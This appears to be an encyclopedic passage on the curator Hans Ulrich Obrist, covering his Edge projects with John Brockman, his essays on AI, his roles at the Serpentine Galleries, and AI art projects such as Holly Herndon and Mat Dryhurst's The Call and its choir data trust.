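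At the beginning of the programme, a voice reads out "What questions are you asking yourself?", the same words Brockman used for Edge's annual question in 1998. Obrist drew on the format. He had already made exhibitions, such as *do it*, by sending many people the same request and collecting their responses.

### Formulae for the 21st Century

Obrist and Brockman first collaborated on a large project in 2007. Obrist told Claassen that it grew out of an interview with Albert Hofmann, the Swiss chemist who first made LSD. At the end, Hofmann drew the drug's chemical formula. It looked so simple that Obrist decided to ask a hundred artists for a formula for the twenty-first century. The replies came in by email and fax, and he pinned them to his office wall at the Serpentine until they covered it. One night the musician Brian Eno brought Brockman to an opening. Brockman saw the wall, declared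 it an Edge project and offered to put the question to his own mailing list.

In Brockman's version, published in Edge's *Formulae for the 21st Century* (2007), he visited Obrist and "within minutes" they had agreed to work together. He mentions neither Hofmann nor the opening. He also remembers sheets from scientists already on the wall, including the physicist David Deutsch and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, whereas Obrist mentions only artists and credits Brockman with bringing in the scientists.

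Obrist must have misdated the visit. He told Brockman in 2008 that it took place "last October", but Edge published the formulae on 13 October 2007, and a German newspaper article about the collaboration, which Edge reprinted, is dated 3 September.

Edge lists about ninety contributors, including Pöppel and Zeilinger, whom Obrist knew from Germany and Japan. The geneticist Craig Venter related the proportions of carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus to life and to the letters of the genetic code. The psychologist Steven Pinker estimated how many thoughts a person could have.

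The physicist Sean Carroll, who also contributed, found some real mathematics among the entries, such as Shing-Tung Yau's sheet on Ricci flow, the method behind the proof of the Poincaré conjecture (*What is Your Equation?*, Carroll, 2007). Many others were "metaphorical pseudo-equations" that used mathematical symbols to express an opinion. Carroll was fond of entries like Rem Koolhaas's, which looked formidable but had little mathematical rigor.

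Carroll understandably enjoyed all this, but it was limited as an exchange between art and science. The contributors all answered the same question, and nobody had to understand or reply to anyone else's sheet. Obrist was more interested in the audience. The popular blog Boing Boing picked the project up, and he told Claassen that hundreds of thousands of people saw it, many of whom would never have come to an art gallery. He regarded the collection as an exhibition without objects, which anyone could download and pin to a wall.

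Brockman also programmed a morning of that October's Experiment Marathon, with scientists giving small demonstrations in the pavilion. The zoologist Seirian Sumner presented an experiment on how ants forage together, and the biologist Lewis Wolpert explained how a growing limb is patterned like the French flag. According to the announcement, the programme also included robots and three-way kissing booths. Artists and scientists did their own experiments in the same space, and Obrist hoped that some of them would start talking, though he did not make them collaborate.

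Brockman came back for later Marathons. The Serpentine held the Map Marathon at the Royal Geographical Society in October 2010. Edge's *Maps for the 21st Century* (2010) records that he collected maps from Edge contributors for the event and moderated a panel with Wolpert and the biologist Armand Leroi. At the Garden Marathon a year later, the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel described cities as gardens of prosperity and innovation, and the environmental researcher Jennifer Jacquet presented a digital totem pole of shameful corporations, chosen with the help of a survey of 500 Americans.

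Eno's talk that day was the closest to Obrist's own thinking. According to Edge, Eno argued that composers were becoming less like architects, who have a full picture of a work before they start, and more like gardeners, who plant seeds and wait. Obrist had likewise argued against master plans for exhibitions since the 1990s.

The 2014 Extinction Marathon, again with Brockman, covered the extinction of cultures as well as species. The artist Susan Hiller contributed a project on dying languages. Obrist worried that handwriting was disappearing, and he tries to keep it alive by posting handwritten notes from artists and scientists on Instagram.

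### The future is blocked

Edge's 2015 question was "What do you think about machines that think?" Obrist began his answer, *The Future Is Blocked To Us* (2015), by narrowing the subject to machines that engineers have coded and that work by computation alone. He left out machines that might be truly sentient.

Most of what follows comes from other people. The British documentary maker Adam Curtis supplies the main idea, which is that we live in a "static culture" that endlessly samples its own past. Curtis sees a risk that thinking machines will reinforce this habit instead of renewing the culture. Obrist agrees and adds that "the future is blocked to us". His example is the recommender system, the software behind "if you liked that, you'll love this". It bases its suggestions on what people have liked before, so they get stuck with an ever narrower version of themselves.

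Obrist's argument explains how recommendations could narrow people's tastes, but he gives no evidence that they do. A system that draws on other users' choices can also lead someone to things they would never have found alone. Nor does he show that software is causing the culture as a whole to repeat itself, since artists were sampling and recycling long before recommender systems existed.

Obrist then asserts that machines will soon do many jobs better and more cheaply than people, making many of us "obsolete". He gives no reasons for this prediction. He presents it as a parallel to the cultural loop, but one does not follow from the other. He goes on to suggest, in a single sentence, that we may be facing a new definition of man and a new civilisation.

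Obrist calls Etel Adnan's view very optimistic. She thought machines might think better than people because they do not tire as fast, and might ask questions that people are not equipped to answer. But she then told him that she had seen a picture of a robot that looked like a medieval suit of armour, and had imagined an old person, alone, falling in love with it. The thought made her cry. Obrist passes this on without comment, and his own remarks don't address the problem of loneliness.

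Obrist's last example is the French artist Philippe Parreno, for whom algorithms have replaced cinema as the model for how we perceive time. Obrist links this to the philosophers Deleuze and Leibniz and closes by asking, without trying to answer, whether machines are "spiritual automatons".

### Making the invisible visible

Obrist's longest text on AI, "Making the Invisible Visible", is one of the 25 essays in Brockman's collection *Possible Minds* (2019). According to the Goethe-Institut's reprint, it originated in a lecture he gave in Saas-Fee, Switzerland, in 2018. He had organised conversations between artists and engineers, and the essay consists largely of what they told him.

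Obrist starts with the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who called art "an early alarm system" for social and technological change. His example is the Korean-born artist Nam June Paik, who was building a robot in 1964, the year of McLuhan's *Understanding Media*. He thinks that artists who work with the internet and AI now give the same kind of early warning. One well-chosen artist is thin evidence for this, since it leaves out the artists whose warnings didn't come true. The clearest warning in the essay also came late. The German artist Hito Steyerl uses the term "artificial stupidity" for Twitter bots, programs of two or three lines that spread political messages. She is right that crude software can have large effects, but people had already used such bots before the Brexit vote and the American election of 2016.

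The essay's best argument also comes from Steyerl. Engineers make pictures to find out what is happening inside a neural network. Google's DeepDream, for example, finds animal shapes in any image it is given. Steyerl points out that these pictures, which many people take for a kind of documentary record, look more like abstract paintings, and that art historians have a much subtler understanding of what an abstract image represents. Obrist concludes that engineers need artists to help interpret the pictures.

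The first half of this is convincing. A picture of how a network works depends on choices about what to show and how, and someone trained to look at images may notice that sooner than an engineer. But that training is not enough to establish whether the picture accurately shows what the network computes. To test that, someone has to change the network or its input and check whether the result is what they would expect from the picture.

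Obrist draws a similar lesson from *Sight Machine* (2017), in which the American artist Trevor Paglen filmed a live performance by the Kronos Quartet and ran the images through software for face detection, object identification and missile guidance. Screens above the stage showed how each program interpreted the musicians. For Obrist, this demonstrates that algorithms are always determined by values and interests. The audience could see that programs built for different purposes pick out different things. This illustrates his point vividly, though extending it to all algorithms is Obrist's own generalization.

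The video artist Rachel Rose is the most sceptical about machines as artists. She says that each decision she makes contains a feeling related to empathy and mortality, and that she would rather have machine learning take over laborious tasks, as Photoshop does, than write a poem or make an image. Obrist adopts this as a "fundamental difference" between human art and computer creativity. Programs have since become very good at writing poems and making images on request. This doesn't refute Rose, because she was talking about where a work comes from, but it does mean that nobody can settle the matter from the results alone.

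The work of other artists in the essay has less to do with the dangers of AI. Suzanne Treister made tarot cards and an imaginary séance about the Macy conferences, where scientists developed cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, between 1946 and 1953. Obrist notices that no visual artist took part in the conferences. Ian Cheng builds simulated worlds whose creatures keep interacting, so no two viewings are the same. Obrist admires Cheng for using AI as a material, while most artists only reflect on it.

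Obrist says that how capable AI will become and what dangers may arise from it are among the most important questions of the day. He leaves the first open. On the dangers, he reports his artists' worries about present-day problems, including manipulated elections and military uses, but he describes AI as "in its infancy" and very far from a superintelligent takeover. His practical proposal comes from the 1960s, when the Artist Placement Group in London wanted an artist in residence in every company and every government. He thinks people could apply the idea to AI, but does not say what such an artist would be allowed to see or change in an AI company.

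The Goethe-Institut also asked Obrist to complete four sentences about AI. He named Pierre Huyghe's *Uumwelt* as his favourite cultural project. His worst nightmare was "that the existential threat is real", a fear he could hold without contradicting the calmer tone of the essay. By 2030 he wanted an app that "defines the ethics of our machines". He may not have meant this too seriously, since the question asked for an app, but somebody would still have to decide which ethics to put into it.

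His fourth answer was that AI needs to address consciousness, because "if we don't know what consciousness is, how can we qualify intelligence?" But researchers measure what a program can do without knowing whether it is conscious, and Obrist had set sentience aside in 2015 to write about machines that think.

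## The Serpentine since 2006: co-director, artistic director and AI

The Serpentine opened in 1970 in a former tea pavilion in Kensington Gardens. It puts on temporary exhibitions and has no permanent collection. Obrist describes it as a *Kunsthalle*, the German name for that kind of gallery. In 2013 it expanded across the bridge into an 1805 gunpowder store, which Zaha Hadid converted and extended. The tea pavilion is now called Serpentine South, and the gunpowder store is called Serpentine North.

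Obrist had worked at the Serpentine once before, on *Take Me (I'm Yours)*, a 1995 exhibition from which visitors could take things home. According to his biography on Edge, he joined the staff in April 2006 as Co-director of Exhibitions and Programmes and Director of International Projects. Julia Peyton-Jones had led the gallery since 1991, and according to ArtsProfessional (2015) she was both its director and the other co-director of exhibitions and programmes. So the two shared the programme, but only she directed the whole institution. Obrist told The Grand Tourist that the Serpentine had created his role for him, as the museum in Paris had done.

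The first project they devised together was about Obrist's favourite subject. They announced it that same month in e-flux's *Agency for Unrealised Projects (AUP)* (2006) as the first of a series of new programmes for the gallery.

### The Pavilion

Peyton-Jones had started the yearly Pavilion in 2000, when she invited Hadid to build on the lawn. Hadid had lived in Britain for many years without completing a building there, and it became a rule that the Pavilion's architect must never have built in the country. Dezeen's *Yana Peel to succeed Julia Peyton-Jones at the Serpentine Galleries* rightly treats the Pavilion as Peyton-Jones's legacy. Oscar Niemeyer and Toyo Ito had each built one before Obrist arrived.

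Obrist was first involved in the Pavilion in 2006, when he held the interview Marathon there. This made the building a place for events as well as something to look at. He says that the Pavilion at first brought famous foreign architects to Britain, and that the gallery later realised it could use the fame of the series to help younger ones. Frida Escobedo, who designed the 2018 Pavilion in her thirties, later won a commission from the Metropolitan Museum in New York. Sumayya Vally was not yet thirty when the gallery chose her.

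Obrist dates the change in policy to 2012 and to Sou Fujimoto, though Fujimoto's Pavilion stood in 2013. Obrist and Peyton-Jones share the credit, since she was still director for the first few years of the new policy and he always says "we" when he tells this story.

### Artistic director from 2016

Peyton-Jones left in 2016 after 25 years. The trustees chose one of their own, the philanthropist and entrepreneur Yana Peel, for the new post of chief executive. Harris (2016), in *Philanthropist Yana Peel appointed chief executive of London's Serpentine Galleries*, called this an unusual decision and reported that Obrist would take on "the new role of artistic director". Many introductions, including the one on The Grand Tourist, wrongly say he has been artistic director since 2006, which is ten years too early.

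It is less clear who decides what. When Peel and later her successor arrived, the official wording was only that the chief executive would work "in partnership" with Obrist. The trustees appoint the chief executive. Peyton-Jones had been both a formidable fundraiser and a maker of exhibitions, and the new titles suggest that the trustees split her job, giving money and management to the chief executive and the programme to Obrist. Public statements by Obrist and Bettina Korek, the present chief executive, fit this division. In 2016 he talked about artists, formats and audiences, while she has talked about funders and a new trustee. But neither has said publicly who would have the final say if they disagreed over an expensive exhibition.

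Peel resigned in June 2019, after media reports about her alleged links to the Israeli cybersecurity company NSO. Korek, who was then running the Frieze art fair in Los Angeles, succeeded her in March 2020, as The Art Newspaper (2019) reported in advance. Korek already knew Obrist well, having led the non-profit that set out to put his interviews online. Korek and Obrist were both still in their posts in autumn 2026. Artdaily's *Serpentine unveils 2027 season featuring Pierre Alechinsky, Adrian Piper, and Matt Copson* (2026) sets out the programme for 2027, which opens with the Belgian painter Pierre Alechinsky in his centenary year. The catalogue will include Obrist's conversation with him.

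ArtReview, a London magazine, ranked Obrist first in its annual Power 100 in 2009 and 2016. SHOWstudio's *Hans Ulrich Obrist* calls this a list of the art world's most powerful people. An anonymous panel helps the magazine compile it by judging how much people have influenced art over the past year. The ranking therefore reflects Obrist's reputation among insiders and is little evidence of the quality of his exhibitions.

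### A technology department

Obrist thinks an institution has to invent new departments as the world changes. He told The Grand Tourist that the Serpentine has added three, for civic projects, ecology and technology. Most museums had no chief technology officer, so the Serpentine appointed one, Ben Vickers, who held the post from 2013 to 2020 and founded what is now the Arts Technologies department. The department's own timeline, Serpentine Arts Technologies (2025), starts in 2013, but the gallery has also given 2014 as the starting date. Its first digital commission came that year, Cécile B. Evans's *AGNES*, a benevolent spambot that was hosted on the gallery's website.

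The French artist Pierre Huyghe made *UUmwelt* (2018–19), Obrist's favourite cultural project on AI, with a laboratory in Kyoto that scans people's brains while they look at or imagine pictures. A neural network generated half-formed reconstructions of the pictures from the scans, and large screens in the gallery showed them in quick succession. Thousands of flies lived in the rooms. Sensors registered the light, the temperature and the movements of flies and visitors, and these readings altered the images.

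Hito Steyerl, who supplied the best argument in Obrist's *Possible Minds* essay, exhibited at the Serpentine in 2019. In her *Power Plants*, neural networks generated videos of plants by predicting the next frame. She also released *Actual RealityOS*, an accompanying open-source tool that she used to show social inequality in the area around the gallery. It turned data into sound and into graphics overlaid on the camera view of visitors' phones. The Serpentine's announcement of *The Call* lists Steyerl's project among the gallery's major AI works, although *Actual RealityOS* was closer to map-making than to machine learning.

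Obrist's personal enthusiasm is for video games. He keeps an Xbox in his office and curated *Worldbuilding*, an exhibition of artists' games that opened in Düsseldorf and travelled to the Centre Pompidou's branch in Metz. For one show, the Serpentine put a replica of its north gallery in the online game Fortnite for ten days. Obrist says that 152 million people "came into contact" with it. That figure probably includes everyone who saw the game's opening page, and far fewer will have looked at the art. His claim that tens of thousands of teenagers then brought their parents to the real gallery is more interesting, though he does not say how anyone counted them.

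### The Call

The gallery's most ambitious AI project was *The Call*, which ran at Serpentine North from 4 October 2024 to 2 February 2025. The artists, Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, are a married couple who make music in Berlin. Their earlier *Holly+* lets anyone sing in Herndon's voice and gives her half of any profits. They also co-founded Spawning, which makes tools that let artists check whether AI companies have trained on their work and opt out. In *All together now* (Jebb, 2024), Herndon says she and Dryhurst had been talking to Obrist for years before the exhibition.

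Herndon and Dryhurst wanted to treat an AI model's training data as art, as well as its output, which is the subject of most discussion of AI. They therefore made their own data. They started from the *Sacred Harp*, a nineteenth-century collection of unaccompanied hymns from the American South. With Algomus, a research group in Lille, they built a program that could write endless new hymns in the same style. They chose some for a songbook designed to cover all the sounds of sung English and the full pitch range of each choir. Herndon also asked the choirs to improvise and to interpret the hymns in their own way.

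In spring 2024 the artists and the Arts Technologies team toured the country and recorded fifteen choirs, mostly in their rehearsal halls. In each choir, eight soloists had close microphones, four more microphones picked up the room, and another recorded sound from every direction in case later models could use it. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Data Card* lists 483 recordings, totalling about 240 gigabytes. The artists then labelled the recordings so they could call up the sound of, say, Salford or Penarth. Dryhurst regards this as creative work. If the labels, recordings or training go wrong, a model may "overfit", sticking so closely to its examples that it cannot produce anything good of its own.

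The hymn-writing program was the first of three models. Ircam, a music research centre in Paris, helped build the second, which responded to a visitor's voice with the voices of a choir. The third composed new pieces from the choir recordings and the artists' whole musical archive. Engineers from Stability AI also helped with the training.

The artists and the architecture studio sub had designed the rooms to look like a chapel, with no computer screens in view. *The Hearth*, at the entrance, was a kind of organ made from 96 of the fans that cool AI processors. The fans played the hymns as they turned at different speeds. *The Wheel* hung from the ceiling like a chandelier, with songbooks around it, and marked where the singers and microphones had stood. Here visitors heard a choir from all sides, as a conductor does. In *The Oratory* they stepped behind a curtain and sang into a microphone,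 and an artificial choir sang back in harmony.

Critics liked the sound and the setting more than the interaction. Kafka (*Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst's "The Call"*, 2024) had feared diagrams of neural networks and was relieved to find an exhibition to enjoy with the senses. Mutambu (*Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst's Call and Response*, 2024) called *The Oratory* a "playful gimmick" and much preferred the new compositions playing around the edge of the gallery. Frankel (*Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst*) compared *The Oratory* to a cheap harmoniser pedal and found learning about the legal side "painfully dry", but still gave the show four stars out of five.

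### Who controls the recordings

The most original part of the project was how it governed the use of the singers' recordings. Artists who object to AI training can usually only opt in or out individually, but the Serpentine tried to let hundreds of singers set terms together. A team of Serpentine curators, legal experts and an independent data steward, Jennifer Ding, acted as a "trusted data intermediary" between the choirs and anyone who wanted to use the recordings. Ding explained the training process to the singers in open online meetings and then surveyed them.

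Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2024), in *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*, report that 4% of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition, while more than 25% were uncomfortable with other people doing so. Over 92% wanted credit for their choir, but 34% wanted it for themselves. Some singers found it dehumanising to hear their performances called "data".

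The researchers conclude that openness about how people will use data can reduce distrust. That may be so, but the singers had also met the two artists and sung their music, and the survey cannot separate these causes. It does show that a single yes or no would have missed what many of them cared about, which was who would use the recordings. (The paper gives "over 100 responses from each of the 15 choirs". For a project with hundreds of singers, 100 is more plausible as the total.)

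A second poll, on licence terms, drew only 37 people, who cast about 700 votes on statements about possible users and uses. About 90% agreed to share the recordings with users who follow the licence, and around 80% accepted non-commercial use if the choirs are credited and anything made from the recordings carries the same terms. Two of the three opinion groups opposed commercial use and public release. With so few voters, the poll is useful for guiding negotiation but is a weak mandate from the choirs as a whole.

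Lawyers then drafted two agreements. One pools the singers' rights as performers and covers permitted uses, security, credit and payment. The other lets soloists, whose voices could identify them, ask the intermediary to exercise their data protection rights for them. Obrist, interviewing the artists for Art Basel, asked how the choirs would "co-own the work", but the agreements give the choirs a say over the use of the recordings rather than ownership. Ivanova and Ding (2025) sensibly put "trust" in quotation marks in the title of their *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper*.

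The intermediary is legally a Serpentine company, so the gallery that commissioned the recordings and exhibited the results now also looks after the singers' rights. The singers had lawyers and an independent steward, but the arrangement would be awkward if they ever had a dispute with the gallery.

Obrist does not appear in the long list of credits in Serpentine's *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst*. Eva Jäger of Arts Technologies curated and led the project, Ruth Waters produced it, and Victoria Ivanova led the data experiment with Ding and Jäger. Obrist contributed the early conversations with the artists, the interview and, as artistic director, a programme that had room for the project. He has also publicised it extensively.

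### Durbin's objection

Obrist ended his memoir with *The Call*. In a discussion of the book in October 2025, Andrew Durbin, the editor of frieze magazine, pressed him on this choice. Durbin suspected that many of the artists Obrist most admires would distrust AI, and asked how he could champion artists while being fascinated by a tool "constantly threatening to eat up and even destroy their work".

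Obrist replied that *The Call* showed artists engaging critically with a technology and influencing how it develops. He said people in Brussels and Westminster had discussed it as a responsible and ethical use of AI.

This answers part of the objection. *The Call* shows that artists can build a good model from recordings whose singers agreed to take part, so taking work without asking is not the only way. But Durbin was asking about artists whose permission nobody seeks, and an agreement with fifteen choirs does not protect them. Artists were then suing Stability AI, which helped to train the models, for allegedly using their pictures without permission. Consent also does not settle whether AI will take away artists' paid work, since a model trained with consent can still compete with them. Obrist gave no example of a law or company policy that had changed because of the exhibition.

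### The display and fellowship of 2026

From 20 July to 6 September 2026 the Serpentine looked back on this work in *processing…*, a free archive display at Serpentine South. Visitors could listen to old recordings, read publications and play a new game by Danielle Brathwaite-Shirley. They could also get a personal printout styled as a till receipt, which Artdaily's *Serpentine South opens interactive archive display on art and advanced technology* (2026) describes as "part data-poem, part divination". The display traced the gallery's interest in technology back to a video festival in 1975 and an early internet installation in *Take Me (I'm Yours)*. It also drew on the 2017 and 2018 Marathons, which dealt with AI and automation.

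In a joint statement for the display, Korek and Obrist promised a new initiative for artists. In September the gallery launched the Future Art Ecosystems R&D Fellowship, named after the research programme that has published the gallery's reports on art and technology since 2020. The Serpentine received nearly 1,000 applications for four places (Right Click Save reports over 1,000). The fellows, Alice Bucknell, Auriea Harvey, Reina Mun and Alfredo Salazar-Caro, each receive £10,000 and mentoring for six months of research into how AI is changing culture and public life. Bucknell is studying AI systems that simulate environments and predict what will happen in them. *Four artists explore AI's effect on culture* (Harris, 2026) reports that Mun is asking what "AI enhancement" means and who gets to define it.

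The money comes from Glass Castle, a philanthropic organisation chaired by the hedge fund manager Suneil Setiya. He also sat on the jury and has become a Serpentine trustee. Other jurors included Herndon, the economist Mariana Mazzucato, Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind and Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap. Technology executives therefore helped choose who would examine the effects of their industry. The executives may know the subject well, but the fellows' independence will depend on whether they feel free to criticise such companies.

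Obrist was not on the jury, but he and Korek welcomed the fellows in another joint statement. Ivanova started Future Art Ecosystems. Tommie Introna, Tsige Tafesse and Kay Watson now lead it, according to Serpentine's *Future Art Ecosystems R&D Fellowship* (2026).
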